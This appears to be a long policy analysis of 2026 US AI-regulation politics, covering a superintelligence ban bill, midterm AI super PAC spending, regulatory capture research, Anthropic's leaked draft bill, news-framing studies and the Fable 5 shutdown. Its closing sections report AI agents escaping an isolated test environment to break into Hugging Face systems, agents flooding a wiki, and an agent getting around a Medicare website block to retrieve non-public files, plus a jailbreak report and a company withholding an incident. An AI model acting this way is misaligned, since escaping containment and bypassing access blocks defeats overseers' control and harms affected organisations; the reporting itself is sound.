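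Trump took the opposite position the day before the details came out, telling the United Nations, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* contrasts this with Casar's warning that superintelligence could kill countless people. The two men meant somewhat different things, because Trump had just announced that the government would call AI in general "super intelligence." His administration does accept some oversight. In June he signed an order creating a voluntary process for developers to share frontier models with the government before release.

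The politics of the ban do not follow party lines neatly. Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, had attended a conference on AI with Sanders the week before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that both men oppose data centres, but neither fact shows that Bannon supports the bill. The bill's prison terms and new federal department are also the kind of tool on which state legislators divided most sharply by party in 2021. A Republican who fears superintelligence would still have to accept a larger government to vote for the bill.

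### The same argument in 33 parliaments

The American argument has parallels abroad. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) examines how politicians in 33 national parliaments spoke about AI and work between January 2023 and April 2026. Chueri and Törnberg searched more than 1.5 million speeches for terms related to AI and automation in many languages, and found 19,411 that might be relevant. A language model then picked out the 5,317 that connected AI with work and recorded whether each speaker described AI as a threat, an opportunity or both, and what the speaker wanted done. The model was not given the speaker's party. On a test set of 538 speeches, it agreed with a human coder about which were relevant in 98% of cases.

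Investment and support for adoption made up 55% of the responses that speakers proposed, compared with 22% for regulation or restriction and 21% for training. Compensation for people who lose out, such as income support, made up 2%. Chueri and Törnberg describe the result as an axis between enabling AI and regulating it.

The radical left was almost alone in mainly favouring regulation. Its speakers called AI a threat to work in about nine in ten of the speeches where they took a clear view. Greens also tended to see a threat, but they proposed regulation and support for adoption about equally often. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities at similar rates and on balance preferred to support adoption. Conservatives, liberals, Christian democrats and the radical right mostly saw opportunity. The radical right's position is surprising, because earlier research found that workers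 exposed to automation are more likely to support radical-right parties.

Parties in government were also more favourable to AI than parties in opposition, after the researchers controlled for party family, country and year. This part of the result probably applies to frontier AI regulation too, because ministers are responsible for growth and investment whatever the risk under discussion, while an opposition party can call for restrictions without having to deal with the consequences. But the comparison does not prove that entering government makes a party more favourable to AI.

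The radical left's isolation is less likely to carry over to frontier AI regulation. When speakers in the study called for regulation, their most common topic was copyright and protection for creative work and the media (36%), followed by safeguards against job losses (27%). Such rules pit employers and technology firms against workers and artists, and right-wing parties have long had reasons to side with business. No comparable interest group stands to lose from preventing a biological attack, so conservatives can support rules against one on national security grounds, as Obernolte's bill shows. In Illinois, legislators of both parties passed duties for frontier AI developers almost unanimously.

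The axis does help explain the divisions among Democrats. European countries often have separate parties for the radical left, the greens and the social democrats, but in the United States all three mostly share one party. Casar wants to restrict the technology and Trahan wants to audit it, and in a multiparty system they might well belong to different parties. The American populist right could differ from its counterparts abroad, though the evidence so far comes mainly from Bannon, who holds no office.

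### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Many Democrats credited the issue of AI. Casar called the result an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". Alex Bores, a former New York legislator, said that allying with the worst parts of the AI industry was "kryptonite for a campaign". He had lost a House primary after the technology industry spent heavily against him.

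Some Republicans partly agreed. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, said the "beat China" message had failed in the places where it needed to work (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*). Another Republican strategist thought the party had done a bad job of explaining how its policies would help ordinary people. A party that sees the problem this way can keep its policies and look for a better slogan.

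Both parties may be reading too much into the result. AI and data centres came last of the five issues in NBC's exit poll, and the successful Democratic campaigns that Miller and colleagues describe were mostly about data centres. But a belief that hostility to AI companies wins votes could still harden the Democrats' position, whether or not it is true.

Democrats have moved towards stronger AI rules but have not agreed on how strong they should be. Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act would let stricter state laws stand and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not backed it by the end of November, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards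 exist, and Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat newly elected to the Senate from Michigan, wants to ban the practice.

There is also considerable evidence against a lasting divide. In November, House members launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with two Democrats and one Republican as co-chairs and more than two dozen members. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have a joint bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking. In September, ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up AI oversight bills after agents had escaped controlled environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

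Data centres, the subject on which Democrats campaigned hardest, have also produced agreement. In July the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved one bill to protect electricity customers from the cost of data centres by 52 votes to 0 and another by 44 to 0, according to its *The House Committee on Energy and Commerce Advances 17 Bills*. However, Republicans could vote for the first bill without defying Trump because it would write one of his pledges into law, so frontier rules would be a harder test of their independence from him.

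The new Democratic majority in the Senate will need Republican help, because most bills there need 60 votes, four more than the Democrats will have, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Democrats who want a frontier AI law before 2029 therefore have a reason to choose audits and incident reports over a new department and prison terms. Those who mainly want an issue for the 2028 election have much less reason to compromise.

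## How do companies and campaign groups try to shape the decision?

The Senate's 60-vote rule makes an AI law easier to stop than to pass. A company that dislikes a clause needs only a committee chair, a block of senators or a president on its side. It usually gains nothing by telling the public that the clause exists, so it can try to keep the argument among insiders. A campaign group that wants a new law and has few allies on the committee tries to draw in people who will take its side, such as parents, trade unions or voters who resent AI companies. Bringing more people into a dispute in this way is the part of politicisation called actor expansion.

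Companies can limit who takes part in a policy debate by making it technical. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a 2024 interview study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, a former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to fight over technical details because they know them best. The staffer compared this to disputing a military plan using the military's own statistics. A British think-tank expert said that it makes a political question, in which many groups have a stake, look like a matter for technocrats. But legislators need technical detail to write a law on testing models, so a company that supplies it may also be helping.

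Supporters and opponents of stricter AI rules both use public campaigns and private lobbying. Opponents of state regulation started the first big advertising campaign over AI, and Anthropic, which publicly calls for stricter rules, privately circulated a draft bill. Companies have also lobbied over the EU's code for general-purpose AI and proposed an American standards body, and OpenAI has taken part in California's ballot initiatives.

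### Two networks of election money

The AI industry's election campaign copies one by the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 the crypto super PAC Fairshake spent heavily against candidates who were sceptical of cryptocurrency, according to *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026). The method is to punish opponents and reward allies in both parties, so that other legislators become more careful. The AI industry's group, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with a former Fairshake adviser as one of its two leaders. By that December two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, had founded Public First to back candidates who wanted AI regulation.

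| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | One light federal framework instead of separate state laws | Stronger safeguards, including state laws |
| Super PACs | Leading the Future, Think Big (for Democrats), American Mission (for Republicans) | Public First, Jobs and Democracy, Defending Our Values (for Republicans) |
| Nonprofit arm | Build American AI | Public First Action |
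| Best-known donors | OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna; investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Backed candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

The spending and election records come from NDTV Profit. Both networks depend on AI money, but Anthropic gave as a company and OpenAI did not. Both companies stress that they are independent of the political groups, although OpenAI's global policy chief was reportedly involved in conceiving Leading the Future, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). Meta set up its own super PAC, partly to counter state regulation. Meta put $65 million into politics and then took back $25 million before the election, according to a reporter quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz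 (thezvi) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

Leading the Future (2025) says it wants a "smart, clear, and consistent" national framework that creates jobs and protects users. Its allies add that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies and help China. But Congress has not passed a national framework, so for now a candidate who opposes state laws is mostly defending voluntary measures.

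*Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* (Birnbaum, February 2026) reported that Anthropic said it was giving because "vast resources" had gone to opponents of AI safeguards, while few organised efforts existed on the other side. A Public First spokesman told The New Republic, in *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*, that the subject was too important to leave to a few billionaires. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had already accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture" by spreading fear. Some campaign finance reformers dislike both networks. Colin McGlynn of the advocacy group Demand Progress Action would rather neither existed, but while such spending is legal, he prefers that some of it support regulation.

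### Counting the money

Published totals for the two networks differ widely, mostly because they measure different things. Many reports say Leading the Future raised $125 million in 2025, but its main committee's federal filing showed receipts of $50.3 million, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). Other parts of the network received some of the difference, and some is probably pledges. In February the group said it had $70 million on hand and tens of millions more "committed", but it had spent only hundreds of thousands on its first two campaigns.

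Public First's finances are harder to follow. The group was barred from using Anthropic's first $20 million donation to influence federal elections, the company told Transformer in April (*Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*). Newspapers had assumed for two months that the money could be used this way, and neither Anthropic nor Public First had corrected them. Transformer argues that the mistake helped Public First by making it look like a match for its rival before it had spent much.

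The restricted money may still have helped candidates indirectly. Under the usual reading of tax law, Public First Action's type of nonprofit must keep election work below half of its spending. If it spends Anthropic's $20 million on public education, it can spend almost $20 million from other donors on elections and stay within the limit. Those donors can remain anonymous. By September the group had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News.

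The spending totals also conflict. The Intercept, a news site, analysed federal records in late October and counted $50.7 million from both networks in the primaries, with only 5% of their direct spending going to contested general-election races. After the election, the two networks' totals added up to at least $117 million ($54 million plus $63 million). Late spending, state races and uncompetitive general elections could explain part of the gap. Public First's own figure may also include costs that do not count as support for a named federal candidate, such as polling or issue advertising. The lower figure is better evidence of direct spending in the primaries, while the higher one is a rough estimate of total spending.

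Reported totals vary even for a single candidate. Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, received over $2 million in support from American Mission, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. NDTV Profit puts the network's spending on her at more than $4.1 million, and Miller and colleagues report $4.8 million from Building the Future, a newer super PAC closely linked to the network. Adding these figures could count the same money twice.

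By any count, AI money was a small part of election spending. Fairshake spent $166 million, and Elon Musk alone spent more than $445 million.

### Alex Bores and the RAISE Act

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, wrote the RAISE Act, which requires frontier developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents. In 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Think Big began advertising against him in December, the month Governor Hochul signed the act.

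Gold reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that the advertisement attacked Bores for wanting to regulate AI at the state level. Think Big presented him as a threat to a sensible national policy. Bores replied that a "handful of AI billionaires" were angry because he had stood up to them, and he used Think Big's spending as proof that the industry feared him.

Think Big spent about $8 million against Bores, and Public First's network spent $15 million for him. He lost the primary in June despite having nearly twice as much money spent on his side, so the result can't show that money decided the race. The attack may still have worked, since Bores might have won without it. A primary also depends on a candidate's record, rivals and local support, and one race isn't enough to separate their effects from that of spending.

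The spending may have worked better as a warning. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, argues that Leading the Future wanted to intimidate legislators into avoiding AI regulation altogether. When a legislator who wrote a state AI law loses, others may become more cautious even if they don't know why he lost. However, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote other state AI laws, won House seats with Public First's help.

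According to NDTV Profit, the attack also mobilised AI safety advocates and provoked protests from OpenAI employees, after which Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the only named Democratic donor to the super PAC, said in October that he would not give again. An insider strategy, such as meeting privately with a committee chair, would have avoided this risk because few people would have heard about it.

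### Why win rates say little

Leading the Future won 85% of its congressional races and Public First 59%. The comparison seems to favour Leading the Future, but it backed many candidates in safe seats. Suppose a group supports 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning, plus 8 who each have a 25% chance. Even if its money changes nothing, it can expect

40 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.25 = 38 + 2 = 40 winners.

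These probabilities are invented, but they produce almost the same record as Leading the Future's. Most of the group's candidates in competitive races lost, including Graham and two Republican House candidates in North Carolina and Montana.

A safe seat can still have a close primary, and money might matter there. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* describes three reliably Republican districts where the group's favourites faced challengers. But President Trump had endorsed two of the three favourites. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* reports that the group also backed front-runners with his support in Senate primaries. Candidates often have both a Trump endorsement and a super PAC's advertisements, so it is impossible to tell from a win which of them mattered.

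Public First's lower win rate may reflect harder races rather than poor spending. Its support for Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, is a more plausible example of influence, because she narrowly won her primary after a Public First super PAC spent more than $1.6 million to support her. A proper test would compare similar races with and without the spending, or at least compare the results with forecasts made before the spending began.

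Candidates who win with a group's support may also still disagree with it on policy. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, who became Florida's governor-elect and came out in favour of state AI regulation. It also backed Jay Obernolte, whose FRONTIER Act would preempt state laws, as the group wants, but would also let the government suspend a dangerous model. Donors may be paying for access more than agreement. Each network has some connection to the House Democrats' commission on AI, which examines AI bills for the party. Foushee is a co-chair, and Think Big endorsed another co-chair, Josh Gottheimer, but did not fund him.

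Many of the advertisements did little to inform voters about AI. One for Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First supported, quoted Trump's praise of her. Another praised Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat whom Think Big supported, for standing up to drug companies. Such advertisements may help a candidate who is friendly to the sponsor, but they do not bring voters into the debate over AI, because viewers may not know there is one. The more important audience is the candidate, who knows about the debate.

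### Evidence in writing

Companies can also influence officials by sending them evidence. US federal agencies must invite and consider written public comments before adopting most new rules. They may also ask for comments before proposing a rule. A common worry is *information capture*, in which companies supply so much technical material that officials come to depend on it.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 40 federal dockets, the files in which agencies collect comments on a subject. They started with 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing copied campaign letters, supplementary files and comments under two pages. A language model extracted the sources each comment cited. On a test set, it found 81% to 90% of the citations that human readers had marked.

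Longer comments cite more sources, so the researchers compared comments of equal length. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. Universities cited 2.4 times as many, civil society groups 2.3 times, government bodies 2.2 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Only individuals cited fewer than businesses, at 0.6 times as many. The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses.

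This is good evidence that companies were not overwhelming agencies with citations. But trade associations, which usually speak for companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did. A company can therefore write a short letter and leave much of the documentation to its association. About 55% of all citations to a commenter's own work came from 38 commenters. Ten of these were businesses, six were trade associations, 13 were civil society groups and nine were universities.

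The computer industry's trade group, CCIA, has also produced its own evidence. Its chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the figure depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast companies would adopt AI.

A citation count also cannot measure influence. One unpublished cost figure from a developer may matter more to an official than ten journal articles, and the count would miss it if the developer gave no source. Many of the dockets have not led to a rule, so Tran and colleagues could not test which comments changed anything. They cite earlier research on other subjects, which found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. They point out that the AI industry has large advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony, none of which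 leaves a citation in a docket.

The researchers call civil society groups "honest brokers", who widen a policymaker's choices, and businesses "issue advocates", who narrow them. Their data are not enough to justify these labels, because they did not record which policies the comments supported. A campaign group may argue for only one option even if it cites many sources.

### What counts as regulatory capture

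Researchers studying private influence mostly have to rely on interviews. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts in early 2024, before any of the frontier laws now in force. They define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that is against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Under this definition, a company that persuades Congress to pass a good law has not captured it.

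The interviewees named these channels most often:

- *Agenda-setting* (15 interviews) means influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider. A company may stress competition with China or offer its own voluntary policy as the model for a law.
- *Advocacy* (13) includes lobbying, private meetings and dinners.
- *Academic capture* (10) works through researchers who depend on companies for money or computing power.
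- *Information management* (9) means withholding unfavourable facts about a model and publicising good ones.
- *Status* (7) is the deference that officials show to technical experts and famous executives.
- *Media capture* (7) is influence on policymakers through the press.

Only four of the study's 17 experts mentioned donations and gifts as an important channel of influence, a finding that now looks dated. The study records what the experts noticed at the time, and none of them worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

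In the classic theory of capture, established companies support overly strict rules, such as licensing requirements, that smaller rivals can't afford to meet. Sacks's accusation against Anthropic fits this theory. Most of the interviewees worried about the opposite, that companies would obtain weak rules or none. The former congressional staffer described a version between the two, in which a large company gets its existing practices written into law, so it has little new to do while its competitors have to catch up.

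Some state laws fit that description. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank review of state bills up to June 2026, found that modest bills reflecting industry practice had become law while the strictest had failed. Capture would produce this pattern, but legislators might also have chosen existing practices because they were known to be workable. To show capture, a critic would have to prove that companies caused the result and that a stricter law would have been better for the public.

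Companies also disagree with each other. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic supported the AI safety language in a Massachusetts bill, while OpenAI objected to it and preferred a requirement like one in Illinois. Anthropic had lobbied Congress against preemption in May 2025 and irritated the White House, according to *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025).

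### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for federal regulation, arguing that Congress should override state laws only if the federal regime was at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. By autumn, the company was showing a few congressional offices a draft bill based on the framework. Politico published the draft on 16 October, and AI safety advocates attacked it, including many who were usually sympathetic to Anthropic.

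The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The critics compared the draft with the framework and with the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July.

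| | Anthropic's framework, June | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Government sets standards and explores licensing | Standards and licences | Evaluators register but certify themselves |
| Blocking a model | Several options, through an agency or the courts | Commerce Secretary can suspend it | Commerce Department must persuade a federal court |
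| State laws | Override narrowly, and only in return for a strong federal law | Override on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Similar override, plus a bar on states suspending models over catastrophic risk |
| Later changes to the rules | Agency can update guidance | Broad power to write rules | Almost no power to write rules |

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought that, without licences, evaluators would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least troublesome audit. Anthropic had warned of "evaluator shopping" in its own framework. The draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, but an evaluator who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient.

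Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode focused on the courts. Under the draft, the judge would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving it available. The court would also give no deference to the Commerce Department or the evaluator (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). Since states would lose the power to suspend a model, Calvin concluded that the bill would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. Bores said that the draft failed the test for preemption that Anthropic had set in June (thezvi, *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*).

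The draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on evaluators' access to information. It would also let a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally. Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier developers had proposed.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said policymakers had asked to see the framework as a bill. He noted that the damage thresholds came from California law and argued that the power to halt a model needs safeguards against abuse. Anthropic had particular reason to worry about abuse because, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government had forced it in June to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Bullock accepted that someone who took safety seriously might limit the executive's powers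 to guard against such abuse.

The draft would stop states from suspending a model, and it would require the judge to weigh the downsides of blocking a model but not the downsides of failing to block it. Those clauses favour developers whoever is president, so distrust of the White House does not explain them, though it could explain why Anthropic wanted a judge to decide. Even so, the episode is not regulatory capture under Wei and colleagues' definition, because Congress has not passed the bill.

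The leak made public an argument that had been confined to a few congressional offices, and it gave advocates a text to criticise. Within four days Anthropic had told lawmakers that its preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it. Cimino said the new version would make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He offered further discussion of the court's power to block a model, but no new wording.

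## How do news coverage and incidents bring a technical question before the public?

Few people outside Congress would have heard of Anthropic's draft bill if Politico had not published it. Most people who learn about AI rules do so from the news. Communication researchers distinguish *agenda-setting*, the influence of coverage on which issues people think about, from *framing*, its influence on which consideration comes to mind when they think about an issue. Agenda-setting connects the two meanings of salience, because voters may give an issue more weight once newspapers have made it more visible.

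A frame is not the same as an opinion. Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, point out that people can argue for or against a technology within the same frame. Take New York's rule that large developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Four journalists could open their reports with these invented sentences:

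| Frame | Opening sentence | What a reader may then ask |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | "AI developers will have 72 hours to tell New York about a dangerous failure." | Is that fast enough? |
| Competition with China | "New York is adding to the duties of American AI developers as Chinese rivals catch up." | Will this slow us down? |
| Jobs | "AI developers must report dangerous failures to New York, but not the jobs their products replace." | Why does the law leave out workers? |
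| Corporate power | "An AI company with $500 million in revenue risks a $1 million fine for hiding a dangerous failure." | Is the fine big enough? |

None of these sentences is false, but someone who reads only the second may oppose a rule that would seem too weak to someone who read the fourth.

### What content analyses find

Zai and colleagues studied one quality newspaper and one tabloid in each of Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States from November 2020 to November 2022. They recorded who spoke in each article, which of six frames they used and whether they were for or against AI. Progress and economic consequences were the most common frames, and most speakers who used them were favourable. Business people and scientists were prominent among the speakers, while ethics received little attention. The sample ends two weeks before the release of ChatGPT, so the study mostly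 describes the debate before it became a political conflict.

The researchers call such debates "event-driven". No election or parliamentary vote sets the timetable, so coverage rises when something happens, and journalists have more say over its focus. The JRC (2025), the European Commission's research service, found a similar pattern in 293,729 mainstream articles on generative AI from January 2022 to July 2025. Coverage peaked in January 2023, after ChatGPT's launch, and again in May 2023 and early 2024. The JRC attributes the peaks to new technology, regulation and geopolitics.

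North American coverage of AI is more cautious than coverage elsewhere, but the difference may have less to do with AI than it seems. For *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) collected 8,924 articles about AI from 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They added 4,000 articles that matched their search terms but were not mainly about AI. Two language models then rated each article's tone and extracted its "moral", the lesson a reader would take from it.

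The models were likely to rate 33% of North American AI articles as negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions. But the figure for North American articles on other subjects was 41%, so AI coverage there was slightly less negative than other news. North American articles were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral. Adjusting for tone reduced that gap to 5.0 points.

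The adjustment may remove too much, since the same models judged both tone and moral, and an article can sound negative because it warns about AI. English-language outlets in China are also an imperfect guide to what most Chinese readers see. Still, the comparison with other news is a good reason not to treat a gloomy article as evidence of special alarm about AI.

A news outlet's political leaning affects which AI dangers it emphasizes. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) covered media in 27 countries. According to a summary in *Multifocal analysis of narratives and representations of the European AI Act* by Meneses-Fernández and Chinea Rodríguez (2026), right-wing outlets emphasized existential risk more, while left-wing European outlets stressed harm to society and legal rights. American parties don't fit this pattern neatly, since the leading bill to ban superintelligence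 comes from the left.

Meneses-Fernández and Chinea Rodríguez studied how four Spanish newspapers covered the AI Act between January 2020 and August 2024. They collected 306 items, removed those with too little text, and labelled passages by theme and tone. Risk was the most common theme, with 488 of 3,965 theme labels. Among specific risks, privacy was labelled 277 times, bias 199 and jobs 135, but existential or philosophical risk only 32. Readers of these newspapers therefore heard that AI was risky, but not much about the dangers that frontier rules are meant to address.

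Corporate lobbying appeared 79 times in the newspaper coverage and digital rights activism 62 times. The newspapers linked lobbying to 34 other themes and activism to two, a greater imbalance than in the number of appearances. The researchers conclude that the coverage seemed written more for politicians, experts and organisations than for the people the Act is meant to protect. Their two coders needed several rounds of discussion to agree fully, so other researchers might label the same articles differently.

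Crum's *The Politicization of the EU's AI Act* sets out to compare coverage of the Act in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* in Germany, *Le Figaro* in France, *NRC* in the Netherlands and *The Irish Times*. The comparison covers how much attention each newspaper gave the Act, which concerns and actors it featured, and whether it presented the conflict as Europe against outsiders or as a trade-off among Europeans. Crum also asks whether differences in coverage follow the size of a country's AI industry or the strength of its existing digital regulators. The abstract reports no results.

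All these studies measure what journalists published. They can't show whether readers changed their minds, and their samples end before the events that brought AI into the headlines in 2026.

### The shutdown of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It was a version of the company's most advanced model, Mythos 5, with extra safeguards against misuse. On 12 June at 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received a government order to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. The company switched the models off for everyone because it saw no other way to comply at once.

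The public learned of the order from Anthropic because the Commerce Department had sent it as a private letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter cited national security but gave no specifics. Anthropic understood that the government had heard of a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. On 1 July, Anthropic confirmed that the report of the jailbreak came from Amazon researchers, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

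The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the finding was. The government was concerned that the method gave users abilities that Anthropic had reserved for Mythos, according to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow, that it had exposed only minor flaws, and that competing models could find them too. Outsiders could not easily judge, because the government had not published its evidence or the standard it applied.

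Others soon framed the shutdown differently. IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out* stressed investors' warnings that the freeze was helping Chinese competitors. The Estonian-language report *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (am.ee, 2026) notes that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, thought the shutdown raised the question of technological sovereignty. TechCentral, a South African outlet, made a similar point about African countries, which have no say in whether Washington lets them use a model.

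Anthropic wanted Congress to define the government's power to block models in a statute, with a fair and transparent process, but did not ask the government to give up that power. The R Street Institute, a think tank, feared that the government could now use export controls against any AI company that became "inconvenient". In July Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a body to test frontier models before release, and the chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the idea.

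The government eased the restrictions on Mythos on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had agreed to work with officials on "protocols and standards" for future models. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. So the episode quickly changed how companies released models, without any new law.

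Work on the FRONTIER Act began before the shutdown. Obernolte and Trahan published the larger draft behind the bill eight days before the order. The bill itself, which includes a power to suspend dangerous models, came six weeks after the shutdown, which may have influenced its details.

### Jacob Coxon's warning

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years training models at Anthropic and OpenAI, announced on 8 September that he had left Anthropic. In posts on X, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

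The posts reached a very large audience, though its size is uncertain. Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) puts it at 100 million people, while Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports over 125 million views of one post. A view means only that the post appeared on a screen, and one person can account for several views.

Coxon's message combined the safety frame, that AI was dangerous, with the corporate-power frame, that a few companies were choosing to run the risk for everyone. His background made it hard to dismiss him as an outsider. He had left before receiving any Anthropic shares, so he did not stand to gain from making its technology sound powerful. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that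 Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan.

However, Coxon was not disclosing a specific violation. Mint reports that he told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but worried about what competition would make companies do later. His evidence was mostly what colleagues had told him in private. A regulator would find those conversations difficult to investigate, unlike an unreported break-in, which leaves records.

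He called for companies to coordinate and thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models, according to Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). President Trump rejected a slowdown and called fears about AI a hoax. A Bloomberg column carried by Mint argued, without citing a poll, that Coxon had "unquestionably" shaken public confidence and that this strengthened the case for outside evaluators.

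The available polls don't show such a shift. The share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast was almost the same in AP-NORC's October poll as in Pew's February one, though the two are only roughly comparable. Coxon may have given people who were already worried a reason to talk about AI or contact a legislator, but neither poll measured that.

The superintelligence ban also shows how the order of events can mislead. Sanders and Casar announced their bill five days before Coxon's posts. They presented its details 15 days after the posts, which makes the bill look like a response to them.

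### OpenAI's disclosures and the Medicare breach

When Coxon called for a slowdown, he cited a "warning shot" in July. During an internal security test, OpenAI's models had got out of the environment meant to isolate them from the internet and broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI acknowledged the incident that month and published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in August.

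On 4 September a group called the Nightingale Collective reported finding about 17,000 posts by AI agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki. Its researchers had reconstructed deleted pages from the site's edit history. *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that OpenAI then admitted it had kept the episode from the public and promised rules for disclosing misbehaviour. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had written about it, and that employees had known for weeks. The story was now about the company's honesty as well as its models. OpenAI disclosed six more cases later that month.

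The Australian case began in June, when OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending. A statistics website belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurer, blocked the agent from some information. The agent got around the block and retrieved files that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on documents released to parliament to show how slowly news of the breach travelled. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed an inbox where the public can report security problems, and the agency responsible for Medicare noticed the message the next day. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Government staff then worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they did.

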